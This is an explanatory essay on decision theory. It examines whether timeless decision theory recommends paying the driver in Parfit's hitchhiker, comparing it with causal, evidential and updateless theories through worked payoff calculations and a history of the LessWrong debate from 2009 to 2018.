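# Does timeless decision theory pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker?

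## The rescue offer, and why causal and evidential agents are left in the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it may not know what will result. A selfish traveller is stuck in a desert. A driver stops, but she will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he will be safe and have no selfish reason to pay. The driver reads faces well, so she can tell that he won't pay, and she drives off.

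Philosophers and AI researchers use the case to compare theories of rational choice. An agent who follows either of the two best-established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), is left in the desert. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, developed timeless decision theory (TDT) partly to avoid such losses. People still disagree about whether it succeeds in this case, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing why CDT and EDT agents are left behind.

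### Parfit's case and Yudkowsky's

The case is named after the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines early in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a ride home, but he cannot pay on the spot. He is also "transparent", in that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He knows that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying the reward after the ride would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger knows it too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert, though he does not die.

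Parfit used the example in an argument about the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them end up achieving those aims less well. The stranded man fits this description. He makes no mistake, since he never does what is worse for him, but he loses the ride because he is disposed always to act this way.

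Yudkowsky raised the stakes in a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong. In his version, which the site's wiki page *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* reproduces, the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial microexpressions, and the fare is $100 from a cash machine in town. Ekman also appears in Yudkowsky's later version, *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a more academic treatment, raises the fare to $1,000 and replaces Ekman with an unnamed driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy.

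The puzzle needs a few stipulations, each of which closes an easy way out:

- Both parties are selfish. The driver will not rescue anyone out of kindness, and the traveller sets no value on gratitude or on keeping his word.
- Nothing enforces the promise. Once in town, the driver has no contract to sue on and no way to take the money.
- Reputation does not count. Some promises, as Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, are ones a person could break secretly, or at a cost to his reputation smaller than what he gains. The promise in the desert has to be one of these.
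- The traveller cannot lie convincingly. If he could, he would say yes, ride to town for nothing and keep his money.

He must also understand himself well enough to work out, while still in the desert, what he will do in town.

As for the stakes, let survival be worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the fare $1,000, and death 0. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000 instead, and so does *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), but adding the same sum to every outcome changes no comparison between them. There are then four combinations:

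| | Driver takes him to town | Driver leaves him |
|---|---|---|
| He would pay in town | $999,000 | 0 |
| He would refuse in town | $1,000,000 | 0 |

In either column of the table, refusing is at least as good as paying. But if the driver never misreads a face, only two of the four cells can occur: $999,000 for someone who would pay and $0 for someone who would refuse. Comparing those two cells favours paying.

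### Two ways to read "if"

Both CDT and EDT start from expected value. To find the expected value of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Parfit's own illustration is an act with nine chances in ten of bringing some benefit and one chance in ten of costing twice as much: its expected value is 0.9 minus 0.2, or seven-tenths of the benefit. In general,

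expected value of an act = sum of P(outcome if act) × value of outcome.

The trouble is that "if" has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes using a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will too, since the coin may well favour heads, but it doesn't cause the next toss to land heads.

An EDT agent asks how probable each outcome is given that he performs an act, and picks the act that would be the best news about his situation. A CDT agent asks what the act would bring about, and treats whatever it cannot affect as fixed. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), an EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases where the act is in fact a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and left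 everything upstream of it unchanged.

An agent also updates before it acts, which means it revises its probabilities to fit what it has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares build updating into their formulas for both theories, so the agent compares its acts given everything it has seen. The observation that matters for the traveller is that he is in town, so he now gives the rescue a probability of 1, whatever probability he gave it in the desert.

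An agent chooses an act, such as handing over $1,000, at a particular moment, given what he knows by then. A policy assigns an act to every observation he might make. The traveller could find himself in town or abandoned, and he has a decision to make only in town, so he has two policies to consider: pay if in town, and refuse if in town. If the driver is never wrong, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth $0 when judged before she decides. But when the acts are judged in town, refusing is worth $1,000 more than paying.

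### The choice in town

The driver's decision depends on what the hitchhiker would do at the cash machine. A CDT agent who has reached it has already survived the desert, and nothing he does now can put him back there. He refuses to pay, because paying would leave him with $999,000 and refusing leaves him with $1,000,000.

As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out, the traveller already knows in the desert that he will reason this way in town, so he cannot honestly say that he will pay. He says it anyway, the driver sees that it is false, and he dies, for a payoff of 0. If she is right only 99% of the time, one such traveller in a hundred is rescued without paying, and the average payoff rises to $10,000.

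The EDT agent also refuses to pay, so he also dies. Among travellers who face this driver, nearly all the payers live and nearly all the refusers die. But once the EDT agent is in town, he already knows that he has survived, and paying cannot make him any surer of it. Given that he is in town, the expected value of paying is $999,000 and that of refusing is $1,000,000, the same figures as before, and the driver's accuracy no longer affects the calculation. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the same pair of verdicts.

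The two agents refuse for different reasons, though, and a blindfold brings this out. Suppose that the driver has made her decision but the traveller cannot tell whether the car is moving. He must settle now, for good, whether $1,000 goes to her on arrival, and this is the very choice she was trying to predict, with 99% accuracy whichever way he goes. The CDT agent reasons that her decision lies in the past. Whatever probability p he gives to being on his way to town, agreeing to pay is worth p × $999,000 and refusing is worth p × $1,000,000, so he refuses. For the EDT agent, agreeing is strong evidence that he is on his way:

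- agree to pay: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
- refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An EDT agent who is blindfolded, and so can't see that he has reached town, agrees at once to pay. If the blindfold comes off before he chooses, he refuses again. The CDT agent refuses whether or not he has seen the town, because his act comes too late to influence the driver, whereas the EDT agent refuses only because he has seen it. Yudkowsky and Soares note the same oddity in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning what a predictor has done.

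### Why he cannot simply resolve to pay

Both agents would commit to paying if they had a way to do so in the desert. Suppose the traveller can use his phone to lock in a $1,000 transfer that goes through when he reaches town and that he cannot cancel. The CDT agent would lock it in, because this causes the driver to see that payment is certain and open the door. With the 99% driver, locking in the payment raises his expected value from $10,000 to $989,010, so he should be willing to pay up to $979,010 to use the phone. Committing is better than remaining free to refuse as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

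Yudkowsky (2010) makes this point in *Timeless Decision Theory* about the standard Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave behind another containing $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes. But if he is offered the chance, before the prediction, to commit irrevocably to taking only the closed box, he accepts, because his commitment will cause the predictor to fill it.

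Yudkowsky reports that a causal theorist could distinguish an agent who binds himself in advance from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted. The agent's wants do not change. Neither do the traveller's, since he would rather keep the $1,000 than lose it both before and after the ride. But his influence changes, because committing himself early affects the driver, while paying later affects only his bank balance. Yudkowsky is not satisfied with this answer. The predictor foresees the choice of an agent who will decide on the spot as easily as that of one who has bound himself, so both get the same money. Yudkowsky suggests that a theory which treats their choices differently is flawed.

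Parfit considers and rejects the objection that, even without the phone, the traveller could simply decide to pay. The traveller knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does what is worse for him. So he knows that he will not pay, and, as Parfit puts it, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do."

Kavka (1983) reaches much the same conclusion in *The Toxin Puzzle*, in which a billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money reaches your account hours before the time for drinking, so you are free to change your mind. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you can see at midnight that by the afternoon you will have no reason to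 drink, and Kavka argues that this stops you from intending to. He holds that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, so you cannot form one just because having it would benefit you, just as you cannot choose a belief for its benefits. You could form the intention if you arranged a penalty for not drinking, such as a legal agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, and the hitchhiker has no way to make one in the desert.

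Parfit thinks it would have been rational for the traveller to become trustworthy years before. If a trustworthy character will serve a man better, the Self-interest Theory itself implies that he should acquire one, for instance by forming new habits. It also implies that when he later acts on that character and pays, the payment is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can similarly say that cultivating a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem may be rational even though taking one box is not. This position is consistent, so a CDT agent's death in the desert does not by itself refute CDT. Its defenders can grant that the traveller prepared badly and still hold that refusing to pay in town is correct.

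David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational, held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was in the agent's interest to acquire. In a 2001 reply, Parfit imagines that we are on a desert island and you keep threatening to set off a bomb to make me your slave, so I sensibly make myself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I hand over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for me to ignore you and die. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by asking whether the disposition serves the agent at the moment of acting. But then his view would no longer support paying the driver, because being trustworthy helps the traveller while he is bargaining for the ride and only costs him money afterwards.

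A theory that updates on the arrival in town faces the same difficulty. It evaluates both of the traveller's options given that the rescue has already happened, so paying looks like a loss of $1,000. It can recommend paying only if it treats the rescue as still depending, in some sense, on what he does at the cash machine. If it also updates on the rescue, can it still treat refusing as the choice that leaves him in the desert?

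## 2009 and 2010: Yudkowsky's argument that a timeless agent pays

In August 2009 Yudkowsky argued that a timeless agent pays the driver, in two LessWrong posts, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. The agent knows it has reached town, but it still counts being left in the desert as the result of refusing. The first post reduces the theory to one instruction: choose as though you control the result of the computation you run, including wherever else something runs or simulates it. It takes several more steps to show why an agent following this instruction would pay for a ride it has already had.

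### Causal graphs and surgery

TDT starts from causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed into a general method for reasoning about cause and effect. A graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky borrows Pearl's example of a slippery pavement. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of these wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. A node's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or indirectly, so the slipperiness is a descendant of the rain.

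Seeing a wet pavement should make you think it more likely that it has rained, but emptying a bucket over the pavement should not. To calculate the bucket's effect, you use an operation called surgery, in which you set the "wet" node by hand, cut the arrows leading into it, leave the probabilities of the season and the rain unchanged, and recalculate the slipperiness.

A CDT agent in effect performs surgery on the node for his own physical act, which here is handing over money at the cash machine. This leaves the driver's prediction unchanged, because the act does not cause the prediction. Yudkowsky also uses surgery, but on a different node.

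### Two calculators

Suppose you inspect two calculators on Earth, each set to multiply 123 by 456, and send one to Mars and the other to Venus. You have not done the multiplication yourself. If the calculator on Mars then shows 56,088, you conclude at once that the one on Venus shows 56,088 too.

An ordinary causal graph does not allow this inference. If neither of two events causes the other, you know everything about their common causes, and you have not observed any joint effect of the two, then learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other. For example, if you haven't read a letter, you can learn what is in a sealed copy on Venus by opening the copy on Mars, but if you read the letter before anyone copied it, opening one copy teaches you nothing new about the other. With the calculators, you have examined the common cause down to the last transistor, yet you can still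 learn about one display by reading the other.

Yudkowsky concludes that the graph lacks a common cause, so he adds a node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about that result, and he says that using it doesn't require believing that numbers float in space and light up screens.

The 2010 paper adds a betting argument in which two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, compute 678 × 987. You know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you have no idea which. You might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows the first number, and another $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows the second. But you would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both of those results appear. If the displays were independent, that bet would be worth $25.

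A decision is also the result of a computation, which Yudkowsky calls the logical output. If the driver works out what the traveller would do, her prediction and his later act are both descendants of the logical output of his decision computation, much as the two displays depend on one product. This is so even though the prediction comes first.

The driver predicts what the traveller will do by reading the traveller's face, without running a copy of the traveller's mind. Yudkowsky argues in 2010 that a quick method can reliably predict the result of a slow one, and gives the example of the young Gauss, who knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. For a predictor who is good but fallible, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches some chance of error. He admits that this is "somewhat ad-hoc", and *Ingredients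 of Timeless Decision Theory* lists among the theory's unsolved problems how to handle computations that, like the driver's, reason about other computations without simulating them.

### The formula

Both 2009 posts give the same rule. The agent chooses the act A that maximises

Σ over outcomes O of U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe).

The pieces are as follows:

- A is one of the available acts, here paying or refusing.
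- O is a possible outcome and U(O) is its value to the agent, as in the dollar figures used so far.
- "This computation yields A" means that the logical output is A. The computation in question is the very one that the formula describes, so the formula refers to itself.
- The box and arrow, □→, stand for "if this were so, that would be so". The agent works this out by surgery, setting the logical output to A, cutting its links to its causes and recalculating its descendants.
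- P(… | rest of universe) is the probability of all this given the other things the agent knows.

Replace "this computation yields A" with "my body performs A" and you have CDT.

Without the surgery, the agent's reasoning about itself could lead it to a false conclusion. Yudkowsky's second post, a reply to Gary Drescher, who also writes on decision theory, opens with an agent choosing among numbered acts, each worth its own number. The agent works out that act 7 is worth 7, then supposes that it takes act 6. Since it knows that it always takes the best act available, it infers that act 6 must be worth at least 7, which is false. Surgery blocks this inference because the agent sets its output directly and may not draw conclusions about what caused it.

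In Newcomb's problem, the TDT agent first sets its logical output to "take only the closed box". The predictor's forecast changes to match, so the box contains $1,000,000. The agent then sets the output to "take both". The forecast changes again, the closed box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. So it takes one box.

An EDT agent also takes one box, but the two theories treat causes differently. In a standard example, a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual view, an EDT agent who enjoys smoking gives it up because lighting a cigarette would be evidence that he has the gene. The TDT agent smokes because the gene is upstream of its decision, and surgery leaves upstream nodes unchanged.

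### What the agent does with facts it already knows

The hitchhiker is harder than Newcomb's problem because the traveller can see that he is in town, whereas nobody can see into the closed box. The formula does not specify how to treat that observation. "Rest of universe" could easily include the fact that he is in town, and given that fact, the driver has picked him up whether he pays or refuses. Refusing would then come out $1,000 better, as it does under CDT and EDT.

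Yudkowsky closes this gap in words, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. The agent takes the starting state of its own computation as given, including what it wants. For example, someone who notices a craving for cigarettes has already learned the bad news about the gene, and learns nothing more about it by smoking. Once the agent has taken its starting state into account, it infers nothing more about the causes of its output. But even if it already knows how the effects of its output turned out, it will "recompute what they would have been if you'd had a different output".

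The traveller's arrival in town could arguably fall under either half of this rule. It is an effect of his logical output, by way of the driver's prediction, but it is also something he knows when he starts to deliberate. Yudkowsky treats it as an effect. (Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the same weeks, avoids the question by not updating on the arrival at all.)

With a perfect driver, the traveller at the cash machine therefore makes two calculations:

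- Set the logical output to "pay". The driver foresees payment and takes him to town, where he hands over the fare. He ends up with $999,000.
- Set it to "refuse". The driver foresees refusal and leaves him in the desert. He ends up with 0.

He pays. In Yudkowsky's own telling the fare is $100, which makes no difference to the reasoning.

This way of applying TDT can be called recomputing the rescue. If the rescue is held fixed instead, the hitchhiker keeps his money. That change reverses the decision even if the rest of the graph and the formula stay the same, so the argument for paying depends entirely on the instruction to recompute known effects. Later readers doubted whether TDT justified that instruction.

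Yudkowsky was criticised for in effect assuming the answer he wanted by letting the prediction vary with the output, and he replied with the example of the calculators. That example gives a reason to draw the prediction as a descendant of the logical output, but no reason to set aside a prediction whose result you have already seen. If anything, it supports the opposite conclusion, since seeing the display on Venus settles what 123 × 456 is, and by the same logic a perfect driver's decision to pick the traveller up settles what the traveller will do.

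Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives a better argument, though it is about Newcomb's problem. He imagines a predictor that runs an exact simulation of an agent called Andy. A CDT agent in Andy's place imagines taking one box while his simulated double takes two, although both run the same computation. Yudkowsky objects that the agent can see this is impossible, just as he can see that 678 × 987 cannot have one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. If the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is a perfect predictor, holding the rescue fixed has the same defect, because the traveller has to imagine refusing to pay after the driver has correctly foreseen that he would pay. If he instead recomputes whether he is rescued, he imagines refusing and being left in the desert, which is at least consistent.

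The traveller can tell, however, that this story is false. Yudkowsky concedes that a timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, because its computation has only one result and it must consider the others. He replies that the agent does not yet know which worlds are impossible, so long as it allows even a tiny chance that further thought will change its mind. A blindfolded traveller could give this reply, but one who has reached town and is certain that the driver never errs can work out from his surroundings that he is going to pay. The argument therefore counts against holding the rescue fixed, but it does not fully vindicate the alternative.

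### Paying without a promise

Yudkowsky's other reason for the rule is that it gives the agent no cause to regret how it decides. He calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it used a different decision algorithm. The CDT traveller in the desert has this wish, and would pay a lot for a phone that could bind him. A traveller who recomputes the rescue doesn't need the phone, because he already decides the way he would have chosen in advance.

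Yudkowsky stresses that the agent decides to pay "in one natural step", without any precommitment or prior resolution. It would pay even if it had not known at the time that anyone was predicting it. For example, the driver might find the traveller unconscious, study him, correctly judge that he would pay, and drive him to town, where he wakes up and learns what happened. Though he promised nothing, he pays if he believes that she was predicting him with reasonable accuracy and not just guessing.

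This also avoids Parfit's difficulty that the traveller cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. A timeless traveller in the desert can foresee that his calculation at the cash machine will favour paying, so he can say "I will pay you" and mean it. Yudkowsky adds that the calculation is simple enough for the driver to follow, so knowing that he is a timeless decision theorist may be enough to convince her that he will pay.

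### What the 2010 paper adds, and what it leaves out

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky said that his theory, properly set up, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen, including Parfit's hitchhiker. *Timeless Decision Theory* quotes Parfit's story in full, but for a purpose other than explaining how the theory solves it.

Yudkowsky answers the objection that predictors who respond to an agent's dispositions are artificial, and that a sensible theory can ignore them. He replies that Parfit's driver is an ordinary selfish person. Rescuing the traveller costs her $20 in food and petrol, and she wants to know whether she will get $100 back. She can treat strangers as black boxes, some of which produce $100 when she takes them out of the desert and others nothing. She isn't trying to punish rationality. Her predictions don't have to be perfect either, because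 CDT's calculation is wrong if even a faint blush from the traveller influences her.

Whether the paper implies that a timeless agent pays depends on whether Parfit's hitchhiker is what Yudkowsky calls a decision-determined problem. In such a problem, an agent's payoff depends only on what sort of decision it makes, not on how it reaches that decision. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor is equally reliable about everyone. A problem in which a superintelligence kills your daughter unless you choose boxes by alphabetical order does not, because the payoff depends on the method of choosing. Yudkowsky describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who knows the payoff for each sort of decision in a decision-determined problem and always makes the decision with the best payoff. He says that a timeless agent with full knowledge of such a problem does whatever Gloria would do.

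If Parfit's hitchhiker belonged to this class, Gloria would pay, because payers do far better than refusers. But Yudkowsky says that it is "not a purely decision-determined problem". Some people may blush more readily than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay. Gloria therefore "shrugs and says 'not applicable'" unless the driver is an ideal predictor like Newcomb's.

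The perfect driver seems to meet that condition, which would support the 2009 verdict on different grounds. But Yudkowsky allows a decision-determined problem to refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. Someone who would refuse to pay in town never gets there, so he never faces the decision for which the driver left him behind. One could fix this mismatch by widening the definition to include decisions that the agent would make if it faced them, but Yudkowsky does not discuss it.

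The paper's closest case to the traveller's position in town is Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, where the agent sees the $1,000,000 before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky replies that any reflectively consistent theory must leave it. This is a claim about how a good theory should behave, and he does not show that TDT's own procedure leaves the $1,000.

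In the later sections, Yudkowsky draws timeless diagrams for the calculators, for Newcomb's problem with the closed box, and for a variant of the smoking case in which people chew gum, but not for the hitchhiker. In his informal description of the decision procedure, the agent works out how good the world would be given each possible output of its computation, and returns the best output. He applies this procedure only to Newcomb's problem. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps, and the paper ends without it.

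The procedure also omits the 2009 instruction to recompute effects that the agent has already observed. It doesn't specify what the agent should do with the knowledge that it is in town, so anyone who builds a timeless agent from the paper alone must decide.

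## 2013 to 2018: the objection that the agent already knows it was rescued

The objection to Yudkowsky's 2009 verdict is that a timeless agent that updates on being in town should refuse to pay, as CDT and EDT agents do. After updating, the agent is certain it was rescued, so paying only costs it $1,000. Adding a node for the logical output does not make the rescue uncertain again.

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) gives a more formal statement of TDT. Altair's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it more precise than Yudkowsky's paper. In Altair's version, EDT, CDT and TDT agents all maximise expected value, and differ only in how they alter the causal graph before calculating probabilities. The TDT agent, as Yudkowsky described, adds a node for its logical output and cuts any arrows that lead into that node.

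These steps don't specify where the traveller should enter the fact that he is in town. If he enters it after the surgery, so that it stays true in both calculations, he holds the rescue fixed and refuses to pay. If he leaves it out, he recomputes the rescue and pays.

Holding the rescue fixed causes a technical problem when the driver is perfect. Once the traveller sets his output to "refuse", the rescue has probability 0 in the graph, so he cannot condition on it. He would also have to cut the link between the driver's prediction and his arrival in town. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the problem disappears, and paying still leaves the traveller $1,000 worse off than refusing.

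### A coin toss the agent cannot affect

The *Decision Theory FAQ*, by crazy88 and a co-author, doesn't say what a TDT agent does in Parfit's hitchhiker, and it has no section on updateless decision theory. But it does say what a TDT agent does in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov published in 2009.

In this puzzle Omega, a superintelligence that predicts people reliably and tells the truth, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

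Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying only costs you $100. According to crazy88, a TDT agent keeps its money because it knows the coin landed tails and that it has nothing to gain by paying.

The same argument seems to apply to the traveller, who knows that the driver picked him up. Yudkowsky's 2009 rule separates the two cases, because it tells the agent to recompute only the effects of its output:

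| | Known facts held fixed | Known effects of the output recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker: pay | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Hitchhiker: refuse | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Mugging after tails: pay | −$100 | −$100 |
| Mugging after tails: refuse | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the hitchhiker assume a perfect driver. Her decision to pick him up is a descendant of his logical output, so it changes when he considers refusing. In the counterfactual mugging, the coin is not a descendant of anything the agent decides. Omega's prediction is a descendant of the agent's output and changes with it, but after tails no money depends on the prediction. Recomputing therefore makes no difference, and the TDT agent refuses to pay.

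So a TDT agent can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega. But this weakens one of Yudkowsky's reasons for the rule, that the agent never wishes it used a different decision algorithm. Before the toss, a TDT agent does wish this, and would give up to $4,950 to bind itself to pay after tails, much as the CDT traveller would give a fortune for a phone that could commit him to paying the driver.

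One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* found it counterintuitive that the mere passage of time should stop a timeless agent from winning. Another called TDT "underspecified" and mentioned Nesov's view that it can be set up by hand to pay. One way would be to make the agent care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. But this changes the agent's goals rather than its decision theory, so it doesn't help an agent that cares only about the real world. An updateless agent pays in both cases with its goals unchanged.

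### Is the hitchhiker a problem for TDT at all?

Yudkowsky himself seems to have had doubts by 2013. In a LessWrong discussion that year, a commenter whom another participant calls Eliezer sorted the theories by the kinds of problem on which each gets the best result:

- CDT works where the payoff depends only on the agent's physical act.
- TDT also works where the payoff depends on the sort of decision the agent makes in the world it actually encounters.
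- UDT also works where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done in situations that it could have encountered but didn't.

The commenter put Parfit's hitchhiker outside TDT's class of problems. The driver asks what the traveller will do if she takes him to town. If she leaves a dishonest traveller behind, he never gets to town, so his payoff depends on a choice that he never faces. The commenter excluded Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes for the same reason. His description of the class resembles the 2010 paper's restriction to decisions that the agent definitely faces, but the paper had not concluded that Parfit's hitchhiker falls outside it.

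This stops short of saying that a TDT agent refuses. TDT is not generally guaranteed to get the best payoff on problems outside the class, but its procedure might still get it. Someone else then remarked that UDT looked strictly more powerful if it could handle the hitchhiker and TDT couldn't. The commenter did not dispute the premise, but answered that UDT had problems of its own, such as blackmail, and that he expected the ultimate theory to look like TDT modified to handle UDT's problems as well.

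The worry about the problem class also raises a difficulty for recomputing. At the cash machine, the traveller is running a computation whose input includes the sight of the town. If he supposes that it outputs "refuse", he imagines a world where the driver leaves him in the desert. In that world he never sees the town and never runs the computation, so he is imagining the result of a decision that nobody there makes. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem with a closed box, because the agent stands in front of the same boxes whatever the predictor did.

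I doubt that this is fatal.

The driver's prediction can depend on what the traveller would do in town even if he never gets there, just as 123 × 456 has a value even if nobody calculates it. In his later treatment of the case, Yudkowsky describes a more physical link between the decision and the prediction. The output of the traveller's algorithm in town determines both whether he pays and his "helpless knowledge" of whether he will pay, which shows on his face in the desert. So the driver reads some trace of the decision the traveller would have made, even if the traveller dies in the desert.

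A driver who ran a full simulation of the traveller in town would close the gap, because the computation would run with the right input even if the real man died. She would also give him a reason to pay that does not require recomputing anything. When he sees the town, he cannot be sure that he isn't the simulation, whose answer decides whether the real traveller lives. Suppose he cares about the real traveller's fate and expects the real traveller to pay. If he is the simulation, paying secures $999,000, and if he is real, it costs $1,000. Even a CDT agent then pays if it puts the chance of being the simulation above 0.1%. A driver who only reads faces gives him no such reason.

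In a later page, last edited in August 2016, Yudkowsky returns to the 2009 verdict. He writes that a timeless agent pays "even without the updateless feature" because it reasons that it would have died in the desert if its algorithm for choosing in the city had output a refusal. He also calls the case structurally similar to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the other problem that the 2013 comment excluded. The page is compatible with that comment if TDT can succeed outside the class of problems it was designed for. But Yudkowsky restates the counterfactual without arguing that an agent who has updated is entitled to use it.

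### The exchange in 2018

The dispute resumed on LessWrong in July 2018, when someone said that TDT gets the hitchhiker wrong, then withdrew the remark because they had meant counterfactual mugging. Someone replied that the original remark was right, because a TDT agent updates on having reached town and so should believe that its decision to pay cannot retroactively affect the driver.

The critics mainly argued that an agent must pay in both Parfit's hitchhiker and the mugging or in neither. An agent refuses in both if it updates on what it has seen and then considers the consequences of its logical output, and pays in both if it doesn't update. The critics also complained that they could find no definition of TDT formal enough to show whether it updates.

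On the other side, a commenter pointed out that someone who tries to refuse the driver never gets the chance, whereas someone who tries to refuse Omega succeeds. On this account, a TDT agent compares the histories of different agents from the start, but not different coin tosses. This is close to the rule about descendants and gives the same two verdicts.

The critics replied that this defence works only if the driver never errs. If she has even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of being wrong, a traveller who would refuse to pay can find himself in town. This is extremely unlikely beforehand, but that no longer matters once he has updated on being there. The defenders conceded the point, and both sides agreed that the hitchhiker problem with an imperfect driver is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

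That concession went too far. An imperfect driver's prediction still depends on the traveller's logical output, unlike Omega's coin, which doesn't depend on anyone's. The driver's error does resemble the coin, because the traveller has no control over whether she misreads him, and his arrival in town is evidence about whether she did. How much this matters depends on the numbers, which nobody in the exchange worked out.

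### A driver who misreads one traveller in a hundred

Suppose the driver misreads 1% of travellers, taking payers for refusers and refusers for payers. A traveller who treats the rescue as fixed still refuses. One who recalculates the chance of rescue for each choice gets the same expected values as the blindfolded EDT agent, $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and so pays.

But he could also use the rescue as evidence before he performs the surgery. In Pearl's method for counterfactuals, one first revises the probabilities of the background factors given what happened, then sets the chosen node, then recalculates its effects. Here the background factor is whether the driver misread him.

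Let q be the probability that the traveller gave to his own output being "pay" before he took the rescue into account. (Altair's agents do treat their own output as uncertain.) There are two ways he could have reached town. Either he is a payer whom she read correctly, with probability 0.99q, or he is a refuser whom she misread, with probability 0.01(1 − q). The chance that she misread him, given that he is in town, is therefore

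m = 0.01(1 − q) / [0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)].

He now keeps m fixed and sets his output. If he pays, she picks him up only if she read him correctly, so paying is worth (1 − m) × $999,000. If he refuses, she picks him up only if she misread him, so refusing is worth m × $1,000,000. Paying is worth more when m is below a threshold just under one half, which means when q is above about 1%.

| Prior probability of paying (q) | Chance she misread him (m) | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
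|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 91% | about $90,000 | about $910,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the traveller does whatever he is sure he will do. If he is sure he will refuse, he takes his rescue as proof that the driver misread him. He then imagines that if he had been a payer, she would have misread that too and left him to die, so he refuses. Yet of those who meet this driver, 99% of the payers reach town and only 1% of the refusers do.

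The cut-off also depends on what kind of mistakes the driver makes. Suppose instead she reads faces perfectly 98% of the time, picks up everyone 1% of the time and drives past everyone the other 1%. She is still right about 99% of payers and 99% of refusers. But a traveller in town now knows that she was not driving past everyone, so paying is worth the full $999,000. Refusing is worth $1,000,000 times the chance that she was picking up everyone. He pays if q is above about 0.001%, a thousandth of the earlier figure. If he is certain that he will refuse, he concludes that she was picking up everyone, and he keeps his $1,000.

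If the driver makes mistakes in the way the table assumes, the cut-off for q is roughly her error rate. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, she therefore gets her money from any traveller who gave himself even a minute chance of paying. Yudkowsky remarked that a deliberating agent should allow a tiny chance of changing its mind, which would be enough here but not if the driver misread one traveller in a hundred.

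Neither Yudkowsky's accounts of the hitchhiker nor Altair's procedure settles whether a TDT agent uses the rescue as evidence in this way. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* defines the result of setting a node "given Z", where Z stands for known facts, but does not specify whether Z includes being in town. The rule in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* covers the causes and effects of the logical output, and the driver's error is neither.

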